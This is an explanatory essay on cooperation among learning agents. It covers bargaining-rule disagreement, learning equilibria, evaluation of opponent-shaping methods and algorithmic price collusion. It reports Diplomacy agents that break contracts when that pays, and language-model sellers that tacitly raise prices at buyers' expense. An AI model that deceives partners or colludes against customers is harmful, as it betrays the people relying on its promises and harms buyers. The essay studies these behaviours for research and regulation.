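Two leaders can both try to cooperate and still fail because they target different outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies agents whose designers chose different bargaining rules. Its simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

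| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the largest sum of payoffs, and Stravinsky gives the largest payoff to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the Nash product. Each of these outcomes pays both players more than their security levels, the average payoffs they can guarantee by choosing at random with suitable odds, whatever the other does. Those levels are about 1.33 for player 1 and 0.67 for player 2. But if player 1 leads towards the largest sum and player 2 towards equality, they choose different concerts every time and each gets 0, which is less than their security level.

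Neither player is cheating, and neither can gain from the mismatch. Threats don't help, because each player regards its own behaviour as cooperative.

Bargaining rules at least narrow the choice. If the two meetings gave payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the first would have the larger sum, minimum and product. Player 2 would prefer the second, but no impartial rule would select it. In a symmetric version of the concert game, the impartial rules all select a fair coin toss between the two meetings, so the difficult cases are asymmetric games.

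### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues used LOLA agents and an extended version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent. The extended agent's cooperative policy can maximise any bargaining rule the designer picks. In this experiment, the rules were the total payoff and the total payoff with a penalty for inequality. They paired agents that had trained together, agents trained separately with the same rule, and agents trained separately with different rules.

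They tested the agents in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious cooperative outcome. They also used two asymmetric bargaining games, the repeated concert game and a new version of the Coin Game with two types of coin. In the new version, the players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking Cooperation coins gives the largest combined reward, but a designer who cares about equality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

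In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a rule, and much worse if they didn't. LOLA agents had this problem even though they weren't given a rule. Agents from different training runs settled on different concerts, so they failed to meet.

In the new Coin Game, an agent aiming for the largest sum also sometimes punished the other player for moving towards a Disagreement coin. It treated the move as a defection, although the other player was following an impartial rule.

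### Flexible agents

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable rules. The agent starts with one rule and picks again at random if the opponent seems to be following a different one from the set. It punishes only behaviour that none of its rules would permit. The table gives the scores in the new Coin Game. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the rules, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

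| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: largest sum | Player 2: equality | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12, and flexibility on either side raised this to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player was flexible. When the players swapped rules, the same disagreement did almost no harm (0.92), probably because a conflict arises only if the disadvantaged player claims extra coins and the other refuses to allow it. The score doesn't show how the players divided the gain, because an outcome that satisfies either rule counts as a success.

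Flexibility has a price. An agent that accepts either rule ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. In the concert game, ignoring the first few mismatches, the designers face these payoffs:

| | Player 2 insists on equality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on the largest sum | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When both players try to lead, their designers' choice of bargaining rules is again a game of chicken. Each designer does best by insisting if the other is flexible and being flexible if the other insists.

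Stastny and colleagues argue that no algorithm can completely remove this trade-off. If player 2 plays its half of the equal outcome as part of an equilibrium, player 1 can't get more than 2. If player 1 plays its half of the largest-sum equilibrium, player 2 can't get more than 1. So when each player insists on its favourite, player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, even if they can communicate. A player can reliably do better than this against stubborn opponents only if those opponents yield, and a player that is willing to yield gives its next opponent a reason to insist.

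An agent with a wider set of rules still avoids the worst outcome. A designer who can't tell how stubborn the opponent will be has less to lose from exploitation (player 1 gets 2 instead of 3 here) than from deadlock (0 instead of 2). The follower also stays above its security level if the designer allows only rules that guarantee this.

### Learning algorithms that are in equilibrium

Players compete to adapt last because a designer can gain by replacing a learner with a Bully. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's efficient learning equilibrium, neither designer can gain by switching algorithms while the other keeps theirs.

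*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to stochastic games and introduced an algorithm that meets the condition in repeated symmetric games. Each agent starts without knowing the payoffs and uses methods close to Q-learning to learn how the players can earn the largest total, how much each player could gain by deviating, and how low the others can keep a deviator's payoff. The agents then play as follows.

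1. Play the policies with the largest total, and swap roles from one game to the next so that everyone benefits equally.
2. Explore at random, but only at times that the agents have agreed on.
3. If a player deviates at any other time, punish it for K games and then return to cooperation.

The number of punishments is

K = (V_d − V_c)/(V_c − V_r), rounded up,

where V_d is the deviator's payoff from deviating, V_c its payoff from cooperating and V_r its payoff under punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, K is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. One punishment exactly cancels the gain, so a designer might add a second to give the deviator a clear reason to stop.

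Swapping roles matters when the best outcome favors one player. In one test game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, but if one player defects alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −3. If they take turns defecting, each averages 3.5.

Jacq and colleagues prove that no single player can raise its long-run average reward by switching to another algorithm. They also paired their agent with selfish Q-learners and policy-gradient learners. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, defecting eventually stopped benefiting the selfish learners because the agent retaliated.

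The guarantee requires that every player see all actions and rewards, that the game be symmetric, and that only one player deviate at a time. The agents must also communicate to agree on when to explore, because otherwise they couldn't tell exploration from defection. A stranger's agent is unlikely to coordinate in this way.

Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020) proposed a related standard for designers with competing goals. Their learning algorithms should be in equilibrium and should produce the best possible payoffs by some measure of total welfare. The paper's algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, trains towards the maximum of a welfare function on a fixed schedule and punishes the other player when it detects a departure from that schedule. It therefore applies tit-for-tat to the opponent's learning as well as its play.

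A game can have more than one equilibrium between learning algorithms. In chicken, a Bully and an algorithm that always gives way are also in equilibrium, as long as neither designer would gain by switching. In a short summary of the work, Riché and Clifton point out that designers who pick an equilibrium independently may do badly, so they need to coordinate when they design their agents. A welfare function makes this easier because the designers only have to agree on a rule, not on every detail of the agents' behaviour. Without that agreement, two learning tit-for-tat agents could punish each other, as Stastny and colleagues' agents did.

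In cases like the spectrum auctions, if two bidders' programmers agreed on an algorithm in advance, that would probably count legally as explicit collusion, even if their programs never exchanged a message.

### Agreements and sanctions in Diplomacy

If agents can talk during the game, they can agree on a target. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that could propose contracts to one another. A contract limited the moves each side could make, and both had to accept it. Agents that could negotiate this way did better than agents that couldn't.

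These results came from agents that always kept their contracts. The researchers then introduced agents that agreed to contracts but broke them when doing so benefited them. The honest agents were vulnerable because they planned their moves expecting the other side to keep its promises.

Two defences reduced the damage. An agent could stop negotiating with a player that had broken a contract, or it could sanction that player by working against it for the rest of the game. Sanctions were the stronger defence and removed most of the advantage of breaking contracts. When Kramár and colleagues optimised an agent to choose when to break contracts with opponents that imposed sanctions, it kept nearly all of them. It broke contracts mostly late in the game, when the others had little opportunity left to retaliate, just as cooperation breaks down in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

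Imposing sanctions lowers an agent's own payoff, as punishing did for Godfather and for the students who refused to be extorted. Each agent would prefer the others to do the punishing, so a designer can't assume that self-interested agents will continue to punish. Two leaders with different targets can negotiate a shared one, but they still need a threat to enforce the agreement.

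## Testing whether both players gain

ShapeLLM's shaper earned 3.96 per round in both stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent also earned 3.96 in stag hunt, but 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the leader's payoff alone can't show whether leading helped both players. Testing a single pairing isn't enough either, because the opponent may be unusually easy to exploit or may not have finished learning. A fuller test has seven steps.

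1. Train two naive learners against each other and record what each earns. Neither player leads, so these payoffs are the baseline.
2. Replace one learner with the leader, and compare the other player's payoff with the baseline and with its security level. A payoff below the security level means that the leader is exploiting a player that defends itself badly. A payoff above the security level but below the baseline means that the player would have done better with nobody leading.
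3. Freeze the leader's policy and train a new opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. This shows whether cooperation still pays an opponent that has had time to look for something better.
4. Pair leaders from different training runs. A leader that relies on habits it shares with its training partners will fail here.
5. Vary the opponent's memory, learning rate and starting policy, one at a time. This shows which learners the leader can lead and which it can exploit.
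6. Report both players' payoffs for every seed, meaning every repetition with different random numbers. An average of 2 can mean that each run paid 2, or that half the runs paid 3 and the other half 1.
7. List everyone else the outcome affects, and measure their gains and losses too.

The new opponent in the third step needs a long time to learn. Khan and colleagues let opponents in the Coin Game learn for 5,000 episodes against shapers that had finished training. The opponent's payoff per episode fell from −3.35 to −4.84 against SHAPER but rose from −4.17 to −3.31 against the Good Shepherd. In Piche and colleagues' language-model study, the retrained opponents began to exploit one of their partners only after about 50 training steps.

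The fourth step can reverse a ranking. In "IPD in the Matrix", M-FOS and the Good Shepherd each did well against naive learners but earned only 1.35 and 1.91 against each other. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each, and two copies of M-FOS earned about 16 each.

### A joint gain that leaves one player worse off

Some studies judge a method by the sum of the players' payoffs, but the sum doesn't show whether both players gain. The made-up payoff table below gives an example. The leader picks the row, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

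| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 7, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 6, 2 |

Top always gives the leader a higher payoff than Bottom, so two naive learners settle on Top and Left and get 3 each. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower's best response is Right, which gives the leader 6 and the follower 2. The joint payoff rises from 6 to 8, but the follower's payoff falls from 3 to 2.

Comparing the follower's payoff only with its security level of 1.2 wouldn't reveal the loss. The outcome is mutually beneficial in the basic sense but fails the stricter standard. The leader could meet that standard by transferring 2 per round to the follower, which would leave both with 4.

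Khan and colleagues' results in the Coin Game follow the same pattern.

| Pair | Leader | Other player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| SHAPER and a naive learner | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| M-FOS (evolution strategies) and a naive learner | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |

With SHAPER, the two players' total rises slightly, but the naive learner loses 3.61. Unlike the loss, the rise is small compared with the variation between seeds. With M-FOS, both players gain.

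### A tournament of learning algorithms

Researchers who propose a new algorithm often test it on very few opponents and games. The experiments in the AWESOME paper, for example, used three algorithms and two games. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, ran a much larger comparison of 11 algorithms:

- Q-learning without memory
- AWESOME
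- Powers and Shoham's algorithm, which bullies first and tests afterwards
- three gradient learners, called GIGA-WoLF, GSA and RV, which shift probability towards actions that pay more
- fictitious play, which best responds to how often the opponent has used each action
- two versions of minimax-Q, which learns the payoffs and plays the defensive strategy they imply
- "determined", which always plays its part of whichever one-round equilibrium pays it most
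- a player that picks actions at random

Determined is similar to Bully, but it chooses only among equilibria, whereas Bully may repeat an action that isn't a best response to the follower's reply.

The researchers generated 600 two-player games from 13 families, with 2 to 10 actions per player and payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. Every algorithm played every other and itself in both roles, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted.

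Q-learning had the highest average payoff at 0.714, but this was not significantly different from RV's 0.710. Both did significantly better than the rest. The random player averaged 0.480. Q-learning was also the best or among the best in 10 of the 13 families. Zawadzki and colleagues hadn't expected such an old method, designed for a single learner in a fixed environment, to beat algorithms designed for games.

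No algorithm was the best choice against every opponent, as these examples show.

| Opponent | Algorithms that did best against it |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Determined, Q-learning, RV |
| Determined | AWESOME, Q-learning, all three gradient learners |
| RV | Determined |
| AWESOME | All three gradient learners |
| Powers and Shoham's algorithm | Determined, all three gradient learners |

Zawadzki and colleagues then treated the choice of algorithm as a one-round game, with the average tournament scores as payoffs. To see how far the result depended on chance, they repeated the analysis on thousands of random subsamples of the matches. In 90.2% of the subsamples, the only equilibrium without randomising was for both players to use Q-learning. In the other 9.8%, it was for one player to use Q-learning and the other to use an algorithm called determined.

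When the only game is chicken, Bully and Q-learning are the best replies to each other, so designers have a reason to be stubborn. Over this wider range of games, a designer who expects to meet Q-learning usually does at least as well by using Q-learning too. But two determined players were in equilibrium in 7 of the 13 families. Stubbornness often does no harm in these games, because 58.5% of them have only one equilibrium, and in many others both players prefer the same equilibrium.

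In the tournament, Q-learning fell short of its security level in only 1.8% of its matches, compared with 7.4% for AWESOME and 28.9% for minimax-Q. Minimax-Q is supposed to guarantee this level, but it probably had trouble learning the payoffs accurately. Both players reached their security levels in 76.8% of Q-learning's matches, so in more than a fifth of its matches Q-learning reached its level and its opponent didn't. Weak opponents such as the random player account for some of these cases, but a ranking by average payoff wouldn't show any of them.

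None of the 11 algorithms makes threats to enforce a deal, and the Q-learner lacks the memory it would need to learn from a threat. The ranking therefore gives little information about Godfather or shapers. Most of the algorithms' settings came from earlier papers, but the researchers adjusted RV's by hand after the published ones did badly. Other algorithms might also have improved with tuning.

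They ran each match only once. They prove that, for a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more matches gives a more precise overall average than repeating the same matches. But one run can't show how much luck affects a particular pairing, which someone testing a single leader needs to know.

### The flaw in the Coin Game

Many tests of shaping use the Coin Game, in which a player defects by taking a coin of the other player's colour. Khan and colleagues found two problems with the game.

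A skilled player can stop a beginner from learning at all. Late in training, a shaper has played many times, while each new opponent starts with a random policy. The shaper can take nearly every coin before the opponent reaches it, which leaves the opponent with too little feedback to improve. The opponent's low score then looks like the result of shaping, although any competent player could have caused it.

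Khan and colleagues recommend checking for this by training a beginner against a fully trained naive learner. If the beginner can't learn to collect a reasonable number of coins, the problem is in the game. Their own beginners learned properly once each player saw the grid centred on its own position instead of from a fixed viewpoint.

The other problem is that the current position often shows what the players have just done. A new coin appears as soon as someone takes one, sometimes on the same square. If both players and a coin are on one square, they almost certainly both went for the last coin, so one of them took a coin of the other's colour. The only other explanation is that the game started that way, which has a probability of 0.12%. An agent without memory can therefore punish some defections using only the current position.

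This explains why the Good Shepherd earned 5.44 in the Coin Game, comparable to SHAPER's 4.63, although it has no memory. The current screen in this version of the game reveals some past behaviour, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich had argued that players who see only the current screen can't sustain cooperation because it hides past behaviour.

The flaw weakens claims that success in the Coin Game shows that a shaper can remember, or can reward and punish long sequences of moves. It also casts doubt on low opponent scores in experiments that didn't check whether the opponent could learn. LOLA's results are less exposed to the first problem, since both agents started untrained and learned together. Results from payoff tables are unaffected, as are those from "IPD in the Matrix", where Khan and colleagues counted coins to confirm that opponents were learning.

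### When the two players are sellers

In the two-item auction, both bidders gained at the seller's expense. Pricing raises the same issue on a larger scale. Two competing shops are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high, so customers pay more as the shops get better at cooperating.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers that each used Q-learning to set prices. Each product cost 1 to supply. The sellers chose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of about 1.93. The competitive price is the equilibrium of the one-round game, and the monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each seller remembered both prices from the previous period. The sellers weren't programmed to cooperate and couldn't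 exchange messages.

The researchers measured success by the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. They ran 1,000 sessions at each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, so they covered part of the fifth step of the test very thoroughly. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole range.

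To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers' behavior had stabilized, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The sellers had learned something like Godfather's strategy by trial and error, except that they returned to cooperation gradually instead of immediately.

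Two further tests support this explanation. Sellers with no memory, which can't punish, made only modest extra profits. The profit gain also fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, because a discount factor that low gives later punishment little weight. Adding sellers weakened collusion but didn't eliminate it, as the gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Random swings in demand lowered the two sellers' gain to 80%, or to 70% when the swings were larger.

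The main weakness is that the sellers learned slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings. That is more than 2,300 years if prices change daily, or 590 days if they change every minute, although prices started to rise much earlier. Another weakness is that both sellers used the same algorithm.

### What the buyers lose

Calvano and colleagues represent buyers only by a demand curve, but that is enough to calculate what buyers lose. In this model, their surplus, meaning the value they get beyond what they pay, is

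0.25 × ln(1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The table applies this formula to three situations. The price of 1.78 was the most common one when both sellers settled on the same price. The middle row is a new calculation for the same market. It assumes that one seller commits to the price that is best for it, given that the other will best respond.

| Situation | Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' surplus |
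|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.72 |
| One commits, the other best responds | 1.64 and 1.55 | 0.24 and 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Both learn to punish price cuts | 1.78 and 1.78 | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.44 |

When both sellers charge 1.78, they gain about 0.20 in total and the buyers lose about 0.28. The market as a whole is worse off, even though the outcome passes every test of mutual benefit for the two players.

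### High prices without threats

In the middle row of the table, prices rise even though neither player punishes the other and the follower does what is best for it at every moment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers strategies that may not respond to the rival at all, and shows that very simple strategies can sustain high prices in a Nash equilibrium of a repeated pricing game. This challenges economists' usual view that collusion requires threats.

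*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) doesn't dispute that buyers pay higher prices in this equilibrium, but it describes the outcome as non-competitive rather than collusive. Collusion needs choices by at least two parties, and here only one of the two sellers behaves non-competitively. The distinction may matter in court.

Prices can also rise because a pricing program misjudges demand. A simple program estimates how sales respond to its own price, then picks the price that looks most profitable. If it doesn't account for competitors, and their prices happen to rise with its own, it loses few customers and underestimates how sensitive buyers are to price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which programs of this general kind reach high prices without punishment or learned threats. A test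 that looks only for retaliation would miss both this case and the seller that commits to a price.

### Sellers that run on language models

Sellers based on language models reach high prices much faster than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a four-seller version of the same market for 200 periods with language models as the sellers. They were small, cheap models from four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times.

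When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers made no extra profit, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Judged by profits alone, that market might look competitive, although its buyers paid more than a monopolist would charge.

In mixed markets, Gemini led prices up, but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price and settled at the highest, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The middle row of the table shows the same effect, with the committed seller earning 0.24 and its follower 0.30. In pricing, the follower can gain more than the leader, and both gain at buyers' expense.

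Lee's results come from one prompt and one simulated market, and larger models that reason at length might behave differently. Even so, the results make the slowness of Q-learning less reassuring.

### Evidence from real markets

Lee also summarises three studies of pricing software outside the laboratory. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, as one would expect if high prices need two programs that respond to each other. Musolff (2022) studied Amazon sellers, some of whom reset their prices to get rivals to raise theirs, and found repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion (coordination without an agreement).

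Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt technology that updates prices faster than their rivals can. The calculation with one committed seller suggests why. A seller that changes its prices slowly is in effect committed to them, and it knows that a faster rival will respond, so it has reason to set a higher price even if neither seller punishes the other.

These findings are consistent with the simulations, but they can't show which mechanism is at work in a given market. High margins could come from learned threats, unequal speeds or badly estimated demand. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, as Calvano and colleagues point out, and collusion is hard to detect from prices alone.

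### An audit that would protect buyers

A regulator could instead test the algorithms' records. Hartline describes a proposal to require sellers to use learning algorithms that provably reach competitive prices. The test measures swap regret, which is the profit a seller missed by not replacing one price with another every time it charged the first.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) explains why both sellers have to pass the audit. A rival can still steer a seller with no swap regret to high prices, but high prices can't last if neither seller has swap regret. The audit would catch the steering rival. In the example with one committed seller, the follower passes because it always plays a best response. The committed seller fails because, at the follower's current price, it could have earned about 0.02 more per period by charging 1.50 instead of 1.64.

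Godfather would fail the same audit, because no agent can both sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and keep its regret low. A regulator could reasonably require low regret from competing shops. But the same requirement for self-driving cars that meet at a one-lane bridge could rule out the punishments that stop other drivers from pushing in.
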